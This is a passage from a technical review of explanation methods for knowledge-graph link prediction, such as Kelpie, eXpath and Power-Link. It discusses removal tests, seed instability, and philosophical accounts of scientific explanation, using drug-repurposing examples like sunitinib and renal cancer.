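Kelpie first filters the triples that contain the subject of the prediction, here sunitinib. It measures how many links separate the entity at the other end of each triple from renal cancer, and keeps the 10, 20 or 30 closest triples. VEGFR2 is two links from renal cancer in the illustration, so its triple would probably be kept, while the triple for a side effect with no nearby connection to the disease would not. Filtering saves time, but Kelpie never tests the discarded triples, even if the model depends heavily on them. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2024) list this filtering among the method's known problems.

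The second stage estimates the effect of removing triples without retraining the whole model. Kelpie makes a copy of sunitinib, called a mimic, with all the drug's triples except the candidates for removal. It then trains the mimic's vector while most of the model stays fixed. If renal cancer ranks much lower for the mimic than for the original, Kelpie counts the missing triples as influential. For sufficient explanations, it adds triples to the other entities instead.

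In the third stage, Kelpie first tests single triples and stops if one has a large enough effect. Otherwise it tries pairs, then sets of three and finally sets of four. With 20 triples left after the filter, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and 4,845 sets of four. Kelpie avoids testing every set by starting with those whose members had the largest individual effects.

That order gives a low priority to a pair of triples that carry the same information, because removing either one changes little while the other remains. Removing both, however, might change the prediction completely.

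### Three faster methods

CRIAGE, Data Poisoning and the AnyBURL explainer usually return one triple per prediction. All three can also be used to attack a model, by altering its training data so that its predictions get worse. The triple whose removal most damages a prediction is a natural candidate for explaining it.

CRIAGE examines triples that share the prediction's object, such as (angiogenesis, contributes to, renal cancer). For each one, it estimates how much the prediction's score would change without it. It uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which takes the slope of the model's training error at the current vectors and assumes that the slope stays constant. This is quick but inexact, because actual retraining could move the vectors a long way.

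Data Poisoning starts from the subject's vector. It works out which small shift of the vector would lower the prediction's score fastest, applies that shift, and rescores the subject's other triples. The best explanation is the triple with the largest value of:

original score − λ × score after the shift

λ is a weight that the user sets. With λ = 1, a triple whose score falls from 5 to 3 gets a value of 2, while one that falls from 5 to 4.8 gets 0.2. The reasoning is that a triple that suffers from the same shift as the prediction probably helped to put the vector where it is. A variant of the method also looks at triples one link further away.

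The AnyBURL explainer finds the highest-confidence rule that leads to the same prediction as the embedding model, and returns a triple that the rule needs. If the best rule were treats(X, renal cancer) ← inhibits(X, VEGFR2), the explainer would return (sunitinib, inhibits, VEGFR2). Because it doesn't use the embedding model's vectors, it can explain any model, including one whose vectors are inaccessible. But the rule describes a regularity in the graph, and the embedding model may have relied on something else.

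### Removing the triples and retraining

To compare the methods, Lonardi and colleagues trained the embedding model ComplEx on FB15k-237 and randomly chose 50 test triples that it ranked first. They used each method to generate necessary explanations for these predictions, then removed all of that method's explanations from the training data at once and retrained the model. They tested Kelpie twice, once with up to four triples per explanation and once with only one.

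| Method | Mean number of triples | Mean rank change | MRR afterwards | Still ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 36 of 50 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 40 of 50 |
| Kelpie, one triple | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 39 of 50 |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 43 of 50 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 48 of 50 |

Kelpie had the largest effect, but most predictions still ranked first after almost four triples per prediction were removed. The model evidently had other evidence, so "necessary" is too strong a word for explanations like these. The removed triples were only the most influential ones that the method could find.

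Explainers with similar averages can also differ in how many predictions they displace. The AnyBURL explainer and CRIAGE have nearly the same mean rank change, but the AnyBURL explainer displaced seven predictions by a total of eight places, while CRIAGE displaced only two by a total of seven. Lonardi and colleagues attribute CRIAGE's figure to a single prediction that fell much further than the rest.

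MRR has the opposite weakness, because it gives most weight to changes near the top. Lonardi and colleagues give the example of two predictions at rank 2. If one method moves both to rank 3, the MRR falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If another moves only one, to rank 4, the total rank change is the same, but the MRR falls only to about 0.38. Among the methods that remove one triple, Data Poisoning does best by mean rank change and Kelpie does best by MRR. Lonardi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several measures along with explanation length.

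Removing all the explanations at once avoids many rounds of retraining, but it makes individual results harder to interpret. If two of the 50 predictions involve the same actor, a triple that explains one may also support the other. The overlap is probably small, since Kelpie removed only about 196 triples in total from a training set of more than 270,000.

### Weighting the links of a subgraph

The triples in a list may not be connected, and each may matter only in combination with others. Subgraph methods look for a set of links that together reproduce the prediction. They suit graph neural networks because they can limit the search to links near the subject or the object. The score from a network with two rounds depends only on the part of the graph within two links of either one, as Chang, Ye and colleagues (2024) explain in *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion*.

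The region can still be very large, averaging 2,335 entities and 51,649 links in one sample of predictions on FB15k-237. GNNExplainer (2019), one of the first explanation methods for graph neural networks, reduces such a region with a mask. The mask gives each link a weight from 0 (no contribution to the prediction) to 1 (full contribution).

GNNExplainer adjusts the weights to maximise the mutual information between the original prediction and the masked graph. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Perdomo-Quinteiro and Belmonte-Hernández give the objective as follows:

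mutual information = H(Y) − H(Y | masked graph)

H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) of the original prediction, and the other term is the uncertainty that remains when the model uses only the masked graph. The original prediction is fixed, so the method only has to minimise the second term. For a predicted link, Chang and colleagues do this by minimising −log(probability of the link given the masked graph).

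Suppose a network gives the link between sunitinib and renal cancer a probability of 0.90. If the mask keeps only the links of the protein path, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is −ln(0.88) ≈ 0.13. If it keeps only those of the side-effect path, the probability is 0.40 and the loss is about 0.92. Training would therefore push the mask towards the protein path. A penalty on large mask weights discourages keeping every link.

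A subgraph can show evidence that no single path contains. For example, the network might give a high score only when both the shared protein and the shared side effect are present. But the mask doesn't show how the links combine to produce the score, and the strongest links may not connect the drug to the disease at all. In an illustration by Chang and colleagues, a subgraph explaining the prediction that New York is in North America includes the fact that the city has a basketball team, the Knicks.

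GNNExplainer trains a new mask for each prediction, and Perdomo-Quinteiro and Belmonte-Hernández note that repeated runs may produce different explanations for the same prediction. A user who sees only one run can't tell which links would reappear in another.

KGExplainer, a 2024 method, extends the subgraph approach to embedding models. It first trains a graph neural network to reproduce the embedding model's scores (distillation), then uses this network to test whether a connected subgraph is sufficient for the prediction. According to Lonardi and colleagues, to make this test possible, KGExplainer holds fixed the vectors of entities more than two links from the subject and object, retrains the nearby vectors on the candidate subgraph, and adds extra triples to connect them to the fixed part.

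KGExplainer can thus keep all three steps of the Paris path, whereas Kelpie's substitute test keeps one. Its weakness is that the fixed vectors contain information from the whole graph, including triples left out of the explanation. Lonardi and colleagues call this data contamination. If the model still makes the prediction, the subgraph may have been sufficient, or the fixed vectors may have supplied what it lacked. The explanation also describes the distilled network, so it applies to the original model only to the extent that the two work alike.

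### Pushing the mask towards a path

PaGE-Link, a 2023 method, keeps GNNExplainer's mask but trains it to favour connected paths. It first applies k-core pruning, which removes entities with few links until every remaining entity has at least k links to the others. This removes a lot of clutter but can also remove useful intermediate steps. In the small sunitinib graph, VEGFR2 and angiogenesis have only two links each, so pruning with k = 3 would delete the protein path before the search began.

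PaGE-Link then trains the mask with two loss terms. The first favours links that preserve the prediction, as in GNNExplainer, and the second favours links that form a path between the subject and the object. In each round of training, the method finds the best paths under the current weights, raises the weights on those paths and lowers the others.

Chang and colleagues argue that this procedure is slow because it searches for the best paths in every round. They add that the early weights are mostly noise, so the method may pick a meaningless path at the start and then strengthen it round after round. Their own method, Power-Link, chooses a path only after training is over.

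Power-Link uses a small neural network to give each link a weight, based on the vectors of that link and of the prediction. During training, it raises the average weight along all paths of a given length between the two ends of the predicted link. It calculates this average from a matrix that holds the weights of all the links between entities. Multiplying the matrix by itself multiplies the weights along each two-step path and adds up the results for each pair of entities. Multiplying by the original matrix again does the same for three-step paths. Power-Link calculates only the subject's row, so it multiplies one row by the matrix each time instead of multiplying the full matrix by itself.

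For example, suppose the three sunitinib paths have these weights:

| Path | Weights of the three links | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.504 |
| Class | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Side-effect | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.120 |

The products add up to 0.724. Power-Link divides this by the number of paths, which gives about 0.241, and takes the cube root because each path has three links. The result, about 0.62, is a typical weight for a link on a path between sunitinib and renal cancer. The goal of training is to raise this figure while preserving the prediction. After training, a single shortest-path search, in which links with high weights count as short, returns the best paths.

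Chang and colleagues tested Power-Link on nine graph neural networks, made by combining three ways of building entity vectors (RGCN, WGCN and CompGCN) with three scoring functions (TransE, DistMult and ConvE). They explained 500 predictions per model on FB15k-237 and 200 on WN18RR. They compared Power-Link with PaGE-Link, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which trains one network to produce masks for many predictions. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer don't return paths, so the researchers ran a shortest-path search on their masks.

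One measure was the share of predictions that dropped when the researchers deleted the links on the best path. The table gives the results for five of the nine models on FB15k-237.

| Model explained | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PaGE-Link | Power-Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGCN + DistMult | 0.558 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.629 |
| WGCN + ConvE | 0.376 | 0.450 | 0.374 | 0.474 |
| WGCN + TransE | 0.378 | 0.346 | 0.340 | 0.376 |
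| RGCN + TransE | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.074 |
| CompGCN + TransE | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

On this measure, Power-Link has only a modest advantage, although Chang and colleagues conclude that it is consistently better. Across the nine models, it ranked first alone for four, tied for first for two, and lost to another method for three. The results depended much more on the model being explained than on the explanation method. Even a readable, well-connected path can have almost no influence on the score. For CompGCN with TransE, deleting the best path lowered only seven of the 500 predictions, whichever method chose the path.

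Another experiment removed each of the two parts of Power-Link's training in turn. For WGCN with DistMult, deleting the best path lowered 62.9% of predictions with the full method and 59.9% without the term that favours paths. Without the term that preserves the prediction, the figure fell to 16.8%. This last version still found paths between the two entities, but it had no information about which ones the model used.

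Power-Link's advantage in speed is clearer. On the sample with 51,649 links per prediction, Power-Link averaged 2.4 seconds per explanation and PaGE-Link averaged 8.0. Power-Link's running time grows with the number of links, the maximum path length and the number of training rounds. PaGE-Link also has to repeat its path search in every round, and that search runs poorly on graphics processors.

Chang and colleagues also asked AI researchers with little knowledge of knowledge graphs to choose the best explanations for 100 predictions. Participants could choose more than one, and they picked Power-Link in 64.7% of 300 evaluations and each of the other three methods in 55.0% to 58.7%. In one example, the model predicted that the film *Limitless* was released in Argentina. Both of Power-Link's paths used release information, while paths from the other methods passed through irrelevant facts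 such as a person's gender. The study measured which explanations people found convincing, which is weaker evidence than a simulatability test would provide, because that test checks whether people can use explanations to predict the model's output.

### Choosing triples with the help of paths

Embedding models don't take the graph as input, so a mask can't be applied to them directly. An early alternative was to search the graph for a path that could explain the prediction. In *Interaction Embeddings for Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs*, Zhang, Paudel and colleagues (2019) looked for paths between the two entities in the predicted link, and for similar cases elsewhere in the graph that supported those paths. They judged the explanations by how many predictions had an explanation and how many similar cases supported each one. A path could do well on both measures without having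 influenced the model.

*eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) combines paths with the removal test. It works in three stages and returns a few triples to remove, with the rules that justify each choice.

First, eXpath finds all paths of up to three links between the subject and the object and groups them by their sequence of relations, much like path types.

Next, it checks whether the model seems to use the relations at both ends of the sequence. For "inhibits" in the protein path, it makes a mimic of sunitinib without any "inhibits" triples and trains the mimic's vector. The relevance of the relation is the share of the score that disappears:

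relevance = 1 − (score with the mimic ÷ score with the original)

If the score falls from 8 to 6, the relevance is 0.25. eXpath does the same for "contributes to" at the disease end and keeps the sequence only if both values are above zero. It then turns the sequence into a rule, calculates the rule's confidence, and reduces that confidence more when fewer known cases support the rule. A confidence of 0.5 falls to 0.25 with ten supporting cases, but only to 0.45 with 90. eXpath also uses narrow rules without a path, such as the rule that a film in Japanese probably comes from Japan.

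Finally, eXpath scores each triple by using noisy-or to combine the confidences of all the rules it takes part in. It then selects the highest-scoring triples, up to four.

Sun and colleagues tested eXpath on twelve combinations of three embedding models and four graphs. For each combination, they chose 100 predictions on which the model did well, removed the explanations, retrained the model and measured the proportional fall in MRR. They averaged the results over five runs. The table also gives the figures for ComplEx on FB15k-237, the combination that Lonardi and colleagues used.

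| Method | Maximum triples | Fall in MRR, all combinations | Fall in MRR, ComplEx on FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Kelpie | 1 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.450 | 0.187 |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 0.492 | 0.172 |
| eXpath | 1 | 0.494 | 0.233 |
| Kelpie | 4 | 0.590 | 0.434 |
| eXpath | 4 | 0.663 | 0.452 |

CRIAGE's overall average covers only eight combinations because it has no results for TransE. For explanations of one triple, eXpath and the AnyBURL explainer are level on average. For explanations of up to four triples, eXpath clearly outperforms Kelpie. It was also faster, taking about 26 seconds per explanation compared with Kelpie's 66.

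Sun and colleagues report a larger fall of 0.709 when they combine eXpath with Kelpie. But for each prediction, the combination keeps whichever explanation lowered the rank more after retraining. Its average fall therefore cannot be smaller than that of either method alone, and part of the improvement may come from choosing the luckier of two noisy results.

Individual cases show why single triples often fail as explanations. For the prediction that the film *Porco Rosso* comes from Japan, the AnyBURL explainer selected the fact that the film is an anime. The rule behind this selection, that anime films come from Japan, has a confidence of 0.846, but removing the fact had no effect on the ConvE model's prediction, which evidently rested on other evidence. eXpath selected the fact that the film's language is Japanese, which appears in four weaker rules, and removing it lowered the MRR by 73%.

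Another prediction was that Jonathan Pryce acted in *At World's End*, the third *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. The AnyBURL explainer chose a triple stating that the second film is the prequel to the third. Removing the triple changed nothing, because the graph also lists the third film as the sequel to the second, so the model could still learn the connection. The failed removal test therefore doesn't show that the model made no use of this information.

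eXpath's rules make its triples easier to understand, but the removal test covers only part of each path. eXpath removes triples that contain the subject or the object. For a path of three links, the middle one contains neither. In the protein path, eXpath could remove (sunitinib, inhibits, VEGFR2) or (angiogenesis, contributes to, renal cancer), but never (VEGFR2, participates in, angiogenesis). The middle link helps to justify the choice of the other two, and a large fall in rank doesn't show that the model used it.

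Paths also matter more on some graphs than on others. When Sun and colleagues removed each type of rule from eXpath in turn, the average effect of a one-triple explanation fell by 27% without the path rules and by 4.5% without the narrow rules. On FB15k-237, however, the narrow rules mattered more. Much of what an embedding model learns from such a graph may be simple associations between properties, which a path would be the wrong way to explain.

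### When retraining changes the prediction by itself

All the removal tests for embedding models compare one trained model with another, but two models can differ even if they train on the same triples. Training starts from random vectors, goes through the triples in random order, and uses randomly chosen false triples for comparison. A number called the seed controls these random choices.

Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, measured how much the random seed affects results. They trained seven types of model on three graphs, using five seeds for each combination. Average scores hardly changed between seeds; ComplEx on FB15k-237, for example, had an MRR of 0.315 with a standard deviation of 0.001. But individual predictions varied widely. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave the same top answer for about 60% of queries or fewer.

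RotatE was especially unstable. On FB15k-237, two runs shared an average of 4.3 of their top ten answers, and for nearly a quarter of the queries, no answer appeared in the top ten of all five runs. TransE was much more stable, with nearly eight shared answers out of ten. Changing only one source of randomness caused about as much variation as changing all of them, and so did training with the same seed on a different type of graphics processor.

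A change in rank after a removal therefore has two possible causes, the missing triples and the retraining. Suppose renal cancer ranks first for sunitinib in the original model. Five new models trained on the complete data rank it 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1, an average of 1.6. Five models trained without the explanation rank it 2, 4, 3, 5 and 2, an average of 3.2. Removing the explanation seems to lower the rank by an average of 2.2 places compared with the original model, but the drop is only 1.6 places compared with the models retrained on the complete data.

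The way researchers choose predictions makes this worse. Lonardi and colleagues selected predictions that already ranked first, so their ranks could only stay the same or fall. Some would probably fall in a new training run even if no triples were removed, so a useless explanation could appear to have a small effect. Their table gives one result per method, without a range across seeds.

Still, noise is unlikely to account for all of the differences. After CRIAGE's removals, 48 of the 50 predictions stayed first, which suggests that retraining alone displaces few of them. Kelpie displaced 14, so the gap between those two methods is probably real. The one-triple version of Kelpie displaced 11 and Data Poisoning displaced 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

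The findings of Méroué and colleagues also cast less doubt on known facts than on new hypotheses. Results were mostly consistent across runs on whether the recorded correct answer ranked in the top ten, and less consistent on the other candidates. The removal tests use recorded answers, so the ranks in those tests may be steadier than the overall figures suggest. But these answers could still move slightly within the top ten from run to run, and the tests count even a fall from first to second place as an effect.

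Comparisons between methods seem to hold up better than individual explanations. Kondylakis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, repeated the original Kelpie experiments and obtained similar numbers. In later tests with ComplEx on FB15k-237, Lonardi and colleagues found that Kelpie's explanations lowered the MRR by 18%, while Sun and colleagues found a fall of 43%, perhaps because the two teams used different training settings and chose their predictions differently. But the five methods that both teams tested came out in the same order by MRR, from Kelpie with up to four triples down to CRIAGE.

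For a single prediction, the best safeguard is to repeat the test with several seeds, both with and without the removed triples. Sun and colleagues averaged over five runs for this reason, noting that TransE's ranks can fluctuate even without removing any triples. Each run requires a full round of training, so this multiplies the computation. Combining several models by voting makes predictions more stable, but Méroué and colleagues found that much of the disagreement remained. Voting also complicates the explanation, because models that predict the same drug may rely on different triples.

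Graph neural networks avoid part of the problem. Chang and colleagues deleted links and reran the same trained network, so retraining noise could not affect the comparison. However, the explanation applies only to that network. A network trained with another seed might rank a different disease first, so there would be a different prediction to explain.

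## Explaining the model's score and explaining the fact

Someone who asks why a model links sunitinib to renal cancer may be asking about the model or about the drug. A developer may want to know why the model gave the triple (sunitinib, treats, renal cancer) a high score. That depends on the training triples, vectors and weights, and researchers can check an explanation by changing the data and retraining the model. A pharmacologist is more likely to want to know why the drug would work against the disease. The explanation then involves proteins, blood vessels and tumours, and checking it takes laboratory work and clinical trials.

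Researchers often confuse explaining a model's score with explaining the fact. Bajorath (2025), in *From scientific theory to duality of predictive artificial intelligence models*, warns that studies of explainable AI often fail to separate model explanation, interpretation and causality, which can mislead readers about a model's performance or relevance. Necessary explanations address only the developer's question about the score. A path could explain either the score or the fact, so it is easy to mistake one kind of explanation for the other.

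### When the two answers differ

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still have no scientific content. Lonardi and colleagues consider a newly found interaction between drugs A and B that raises the score of the triple (A, treats, C). Suppose that adding (sunitinib, interacts with, sorafenib) to the training data moves renal cancer from rank 8 to rank 1 in the model's predictions of what sunitinib treats. The added triple correctly explains the new rank, but it gives no reason to expect sunitinib to act on a tumour, because an interaction means only that one drug alters the effects of the other, sometimes dangerously. The model may have learned that drugs for the same disease often have recorded interactions, perhaps because researchers are more likely to test such drugs together. Lonardi and colleagues conclude that such explanations do not reveal causes in the real world, and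 that only laboratory tests could show whether the interaction improves treatment.

A path can also explain the fact without explaining the model's score. Nunes and colleagues give the example of minoxidil, a blood-pressure drug that later became a treatment for hair loss. Minoxidil increases VEGF, the growth factor that activates VEGFR2, and VEGF helps hair follicles survive. Suppose an embedding model ranks hair loss first for minoxidil because the drug shares side effects with another hair-loss treatment. If we delete the triples about VEGF and retrain the model, the rank stays at 1, but if we delete the side-effect triples instead and retrain, it falls to 40. The path through VEGF is scientifically sound, but it played no part in the prediction. A pharmacologist could still use this path, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to know why the same model also recommends a useless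 drug.

### Three meanings of "fidelity"

Researchers use "fidelity" for at least three properties of an explanation. In REx, the path-finding method of Nunes and colleagues, fidelity is 1 if the path ends at the object of the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. The protein path, the class path and the side-effect path for sunitinib all end at renal cancer, so each has a fidelity of 1. Fidelity in this sense does not depend on which model proposed the hypothesis. Nevertheless, in an article for a wider audience, Nunes and colleagues describe such paths as "faithful to the prediction", which many readers will take as describing the model's reasoning.

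In research on embedding models and graph neural networks, an explanation is faithful if its triples affect the model's score. A path can pass the REx test without affecting the score. In Chang and colleagues' tests, deleting the best path almost never lowered one network's prediction.

A third meaning is agreement with mechanisms that experts have written down. Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi (2026), in *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs*, present TESSERA, which uses a language model to judge which links look promising and a search program to assemble them into paths. They compare its paths with the curated mechanisms in DrugMechDB. For benazepril, a drug for high blood pressure, both the curated path and TESSERA's show the drug blocking the enzyme ACE and so lowering the hormone angiotensin II. The curated path then continues through the kidney's absorption of sodium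 and water, while TESSERA's continues through the release of another hormone, aldosterone. No complete path matches, so the exact path agreement score is 0, although Jakhar and colleagues consider TESSERA's path biologically coherent.

| Meaning of fidelity | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The path reaches the object (REx) | See where the path ends | Whether its triples affected the score of the model that made the prediction |
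| The triples affect the score | Remove them and compare ranks | Whether they describe a mechanism |
| The path matches curated knowledge (TESSERA) | Compare it with an expert's version | Whether the model used it |

### The argument for scientific explanations

Nunes and colleagues argue that a link predictor can serve as a scientific tool only if scientists can also explain its predictions scientifically. Their argument has four premises:

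1. Attribution methods, which measure how much each input contributes to a prediction, only identify influential inputs.
2. Statistical relevance does not amount to a causal account.
3. Science needs accounts that fit existing knowledge.
4. Paths in a knowledge graph can supply such accounts.

The premise about attribution is accurate for methods such as Kelpie and the AnyBURL explainer, which return triples, but these methods still explain something. *Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (Keas, 2017) describes an account by the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward, in which explaining something means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A removal test answers such a question by showing how renal cancer would have ranked if the training data had lacked these triples. A necessary explanation can therefore be a good causal explanation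 of the score, though it doesn't explain the drug's effect on the disease.

The premise about statistics comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who first held the opposite view. In 1971 Salmon proposed that to explain an event is to list the factors that are statistically relevant to it, along with the probabilities. A factor C is relevant to an outcome B in a population A if it changes the outcome's probability:

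P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Salmon's best-known example concerns a barometer and a storm. Suppose storms occur on 20% of all days but on 70% of days when the barometer falls. The barometer is then statistically relevant to the storm but does not cause it, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Salmon tried to handle such cases statistically. Once we know that the pressure has dropped, learning that the barometer has fallen does not change the probability of a storm, so the explanation does not include the barometer.

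This doesn't settle what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that the same pattern of probabilities would arise if the barometer changed the pressure and the pressure brought the storm, or if the storm changed the pressure and the pressure moved the barometer. We rule out both because we know how barometers work, not because of the statistics.

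By 1978 Salmon had given up the earlier view and denied that a list of relevant factors was a complete explanation, "or much of anything in the way of an explanation" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Wesley Salmon*). In his 1984 book he set out to put the "cause" back into "because", in the phrase Campaner (2012) uses in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*. Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, describes the new account as having two stages, in which scientists first collect the statistical relations and then describe the causal processes behind them. Only the causal claims explain, and the statistics are evidence for them.

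A link predictor's score is like the barometer. It may be a reliable sign that a drug works without explaining why. But Salmon was writing about events in nature, not machine learning, so this premise counts against attribution methods only when someone offers their output as an explanation of the drug's effect.

The third premise, about existing knowledge, reflects a worry about spurious correlations. Nunes and colleagues want explanations to show that a prediction makes sense given current science. Pesquita (2025) similarly hopes for AI results that scientists can verify against existing evidence, in *Knowledge Graphs for Explainable Scientific Discovery*.

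A missing mechanism is a poor reason to reject a hypothesis with strong evidence behind it. Keas recounts that the theory of continental drift lacked a plausible mechanism for decades. Geologists widely accepted its successor, plate tectonics, in the late 1960s because of new evidence from the sea floor, although they still could not adequately explain what moved the plates. Most repurposing predictions have weaker support, with a score but no trial results, so a mechanism matters more for them.

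The last premise is only that paths *can* supply scientific accounts. A path names intermediate steps, which a list of triples need not do. But Nunes and colleagues give, as one example of a causal mechanism, a path from the cancer drug vincristine to lymphatic cancer, then to the gene TIA1, and then to blood cancer. Both links through the gene are "associated with", which may mean only the kind of statistical relation that Salmon came to regard as insufficient.

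Even a chain of real causes may fail to explain an outcome. Hitchcock made this objection to Salmon's 1984 theory with a billiards example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A cue leaves chalk on the white ball, which passes some of it to another ball when they collide. The chalk has travelled along a real causal chain, but it has nothing to do with why the second ball moves. Another example is a man who takes birth control pills. The pills dissolve and enter his bloodstream, but this doesn't explain why he doesn't become pregnant. In the same way, a path might trace real effects of sunitinib that make no difference to the tumour.

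### Keas and Durán on good explanations

Nunes and colleagues use a list of theoretical virtues, the traits that make a theory worth accepting, to separate good paths from bad ones. Keas identifies twelve such virtues and sorts them into four classes.

| Class | Virtue | A theory has it if |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Evidential accuracy | it fits the observations |
| | Causal adequacy | its causes could plausibly produce the effects |
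| | Explanatory depth | it traces causes further back or answers more what-if questions |
| Coherential | Internal consistency | its parts do not contradict one another |
| | Internal coherence | its parts form a plausible whole, without makeshift additions |
| | Universal coherence | it agrees with other well-founded beliefs |
| Aesthetic | Beauty | it gives aesthetic pleasure to informed people |
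| | Simplicity | it explains the same facts as its rivals with less content |
| | Unification | it explains more kinds of fact than its rivals with the same content |
| Diachronic | Durability | it has survived testing |
| | Fruitfulness | it has led to further discoveries |
| | Applicability | it has guided successful action, such as new technology |

A diachronic virtue takes time to appear. Keas places the other three classes in decreasing order of importance for judging whether a theory is true, with the evidential virtues first. The aesthetic virtues may not be direct evidence of truth. The evidential virtues are also ordered, since causal adequacy typically requires evidential accuracy, and explanatory depth requires causal adequacy. Newton's account of falling bodies, for instance, was deeper than Galileo's because it also covered falls from any height and towards a planet of a different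 mass.

Durán (2021), in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, is concerned with the structure of an explanation. A scientific explanation needs an explanandum (what needs explaining), an explanans (what does the explaining) and an explanatory relation between the two. These terms help to separate the developer's question from the pharmacologist's:

| Part | Explaining the score | Explaining the fact |
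|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | Renal cancer ranks first for sunitinib | Sunitinib acts against renal cancer |
| Explanans | Certain training triples | Sunitinib inhibits VEGFR2, and the tumour needs new blood vessels |
| Explanatory relation | Removing the triples lowers the rank | The inhibition slows the growth of the vessels and so of the tumour |

Durán also objects that people have long treated classifications as explanations. A model that labels a drug and a disease as a "treats" pair has classified them but not explained the link, even if its confidence is high. A full account must also consider who receives the explanation and in what setting, since a doctor and a chemist may need different things from it.

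Nunes and colleagues cite Durán to support the claim that AI must produce scientific explanations to be useful in science. But Durán stays neutral between theories of explanation, so the further claim that these explanations should be causal rests on Salmon.

### How the five criteria follow

Nunes and colleagues set the diachronic virtues aside because nobody can assess them when an explanation is new. From the rest, they derive five challenges for anyone who explains a hypothesis with paths. These are the five criteria:

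- Causal detail comes from causal adequacy and explanatory depth, and requires the explanation to name the intermediate causes between the drug and the disease.
- Relevance requires those intermediate steps to be specific enough to give scientific insight, unlike the class path, which explains sunitinib's effect on renal cancer by saying that cancer drugs treat cancer.
- Completeness requires the explanation to include all the factors an adequate account needs, since causal adequacy often depends on several causes that interact.
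- Universal coherence keeps its name from Keas's list and requires the explanation to fit established knowledge outside itself.
- Simplicity, also on Keas's list, requires the explanation to contain no more than it needs.

The relevance criterion has no direct counterpart among the twelve virtues, and it isn't what philosophers usually mean by explanatory relevance. The chalk on a billiard ball is a very specific detail, but it makes no difference to the ball's motion. Similarly, a path through a rarely mentioned protein could be specific without being explanatory.

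The more serious difference is that the five criteria leave out evidential accuracy, the foundation of Keas's system. None of them tests whether sunitinib helps patients with renal cancer, so an explanation could score well on all five even if the hypothesis were false. This is a bigger problem for a single untested link than for a theory that already accounts for many observations, which is what Keas had in mind.

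### Paths between almost everything

One objection to path explanations is that they are too easy to find. Jakhar and colleagues searched a version of the Multiscale Interactome with 29,698 nodes and 921,953 links, an average of 31 outgoing links per node. From a typical node, this gives the following numbers of walks:

| Steps | Walks | Walks per node in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.001 |
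| 2 | 31² = 961 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 31³ ≈ 29,800 | 1 |
| 4 | 31⁴ ≈ 924,000 | 31 |

By a rough count, there are already about as many walks as nodes after three steps. Many of these walks end at the same node, so some other nodes aren't reached in three steps. The count also uses an average, but the number of outgoing links varies widely, with one node having 2,299 and most having far fewer.

A second figure supports the objection without relying on averages. Jakhar and colleagues report that 92% of the nodes are in one region where every node can reach every other by following links in their recorded direction. A drug with even one target in this region has a path to every disease that the region links to, whether or not the drug treats it.

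The mere existence of a path therefore explains very little. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) cites the philosopher McDonnell's advice that good explanations should be contrastive, meaning they should show why one thing happened and not another. If sunitinib has paths to both asthma and renal cancer, the existence of a path can't show why the drug would treat one and not the other.

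Some types of path are much rarer than others. In Hetionet, only 0.36% of drug–disease pairs have a recorded treatment link, and this example treats all the others as non-treatments. If a path of any type joined 99% of the treatment pairs and 95% of the others, finding one would raise the probability of a treatment only from 0.36% to 0.38%. If a particular type of path joined 30% of the treatment pairs but only 1% of the others, finding one would raise the probability to nearly 10%. The objection therefore defeats explanations that rely on the existence of any path at all, but not those that rely on a type of path much more common among treatment pairs than among other pairs.

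The way a program selects paths affects the explanations it produces. In the graph that Jakhar and colleagues searched, 84% of the links are interactions between two proteins. When their program gave every available link the same initial weight, it found about 20 paths per drug–disease pair, and 39% of these consisted only of protein interactions. When a language model supplied the weights, the program found less than half as many paths, and only 13% consisted entirely of protein interactions. Three language models, including the one that supplied the weights, rated the explanations from the weighted search as more coherent and more concise. These ratings show that selection can remove clutter, but they don't show that the remaining paths are true.

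Nunes and colleagues remark that REx finds no explanation in many cases, which seems to conflict with the abundance of paths. They suggest that the graph may be incomplete or that scientific evidence may be lacking. Another possible reason is that the agent searches without access to the correct disease and can take only a few steps, so it may end somewhere else even though a path exists. A failed search is therefore weak evidence against a hypothesis, and a successful search may also provide only weak support.

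### A plausible path for a wrong prediction

A path can also make a wrong prediction more convincing, because someone who sees a high score next to a sensible mechanism may treat them as two separate reasons to believe it. Reasoning from mechanisms has led to mistakes in medicine before, and *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* lists among its counter-arguments that such reasoning is highly fallible and that empirical results sometimes contradict it.

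Path searches make the problem worse because they search only for supporting evidence. REx rewards a path only if it reaches the disease, so its output can include reasons sunitinib might treat renal cancer but none why it might fail. For a false hypothesis, such as that prednisone treats osteoporosis, the same search may return an equally neat path, because many links don't record whether an effect is helpful or harmful.

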